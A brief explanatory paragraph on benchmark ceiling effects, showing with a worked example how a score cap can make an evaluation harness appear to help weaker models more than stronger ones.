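A ceiling on scores can also make a harness seem to help some models more than others, regardless of how well it suits them. If a better harness adds 10 points to most scores, a model at 60% rises to 70%, but a model at 96% can rise only to 100%, so the gap shrinks from 36 points to 30. Testing on harder tasks would show whether the stronger model benefits less from the harness or just has no room left to improve.
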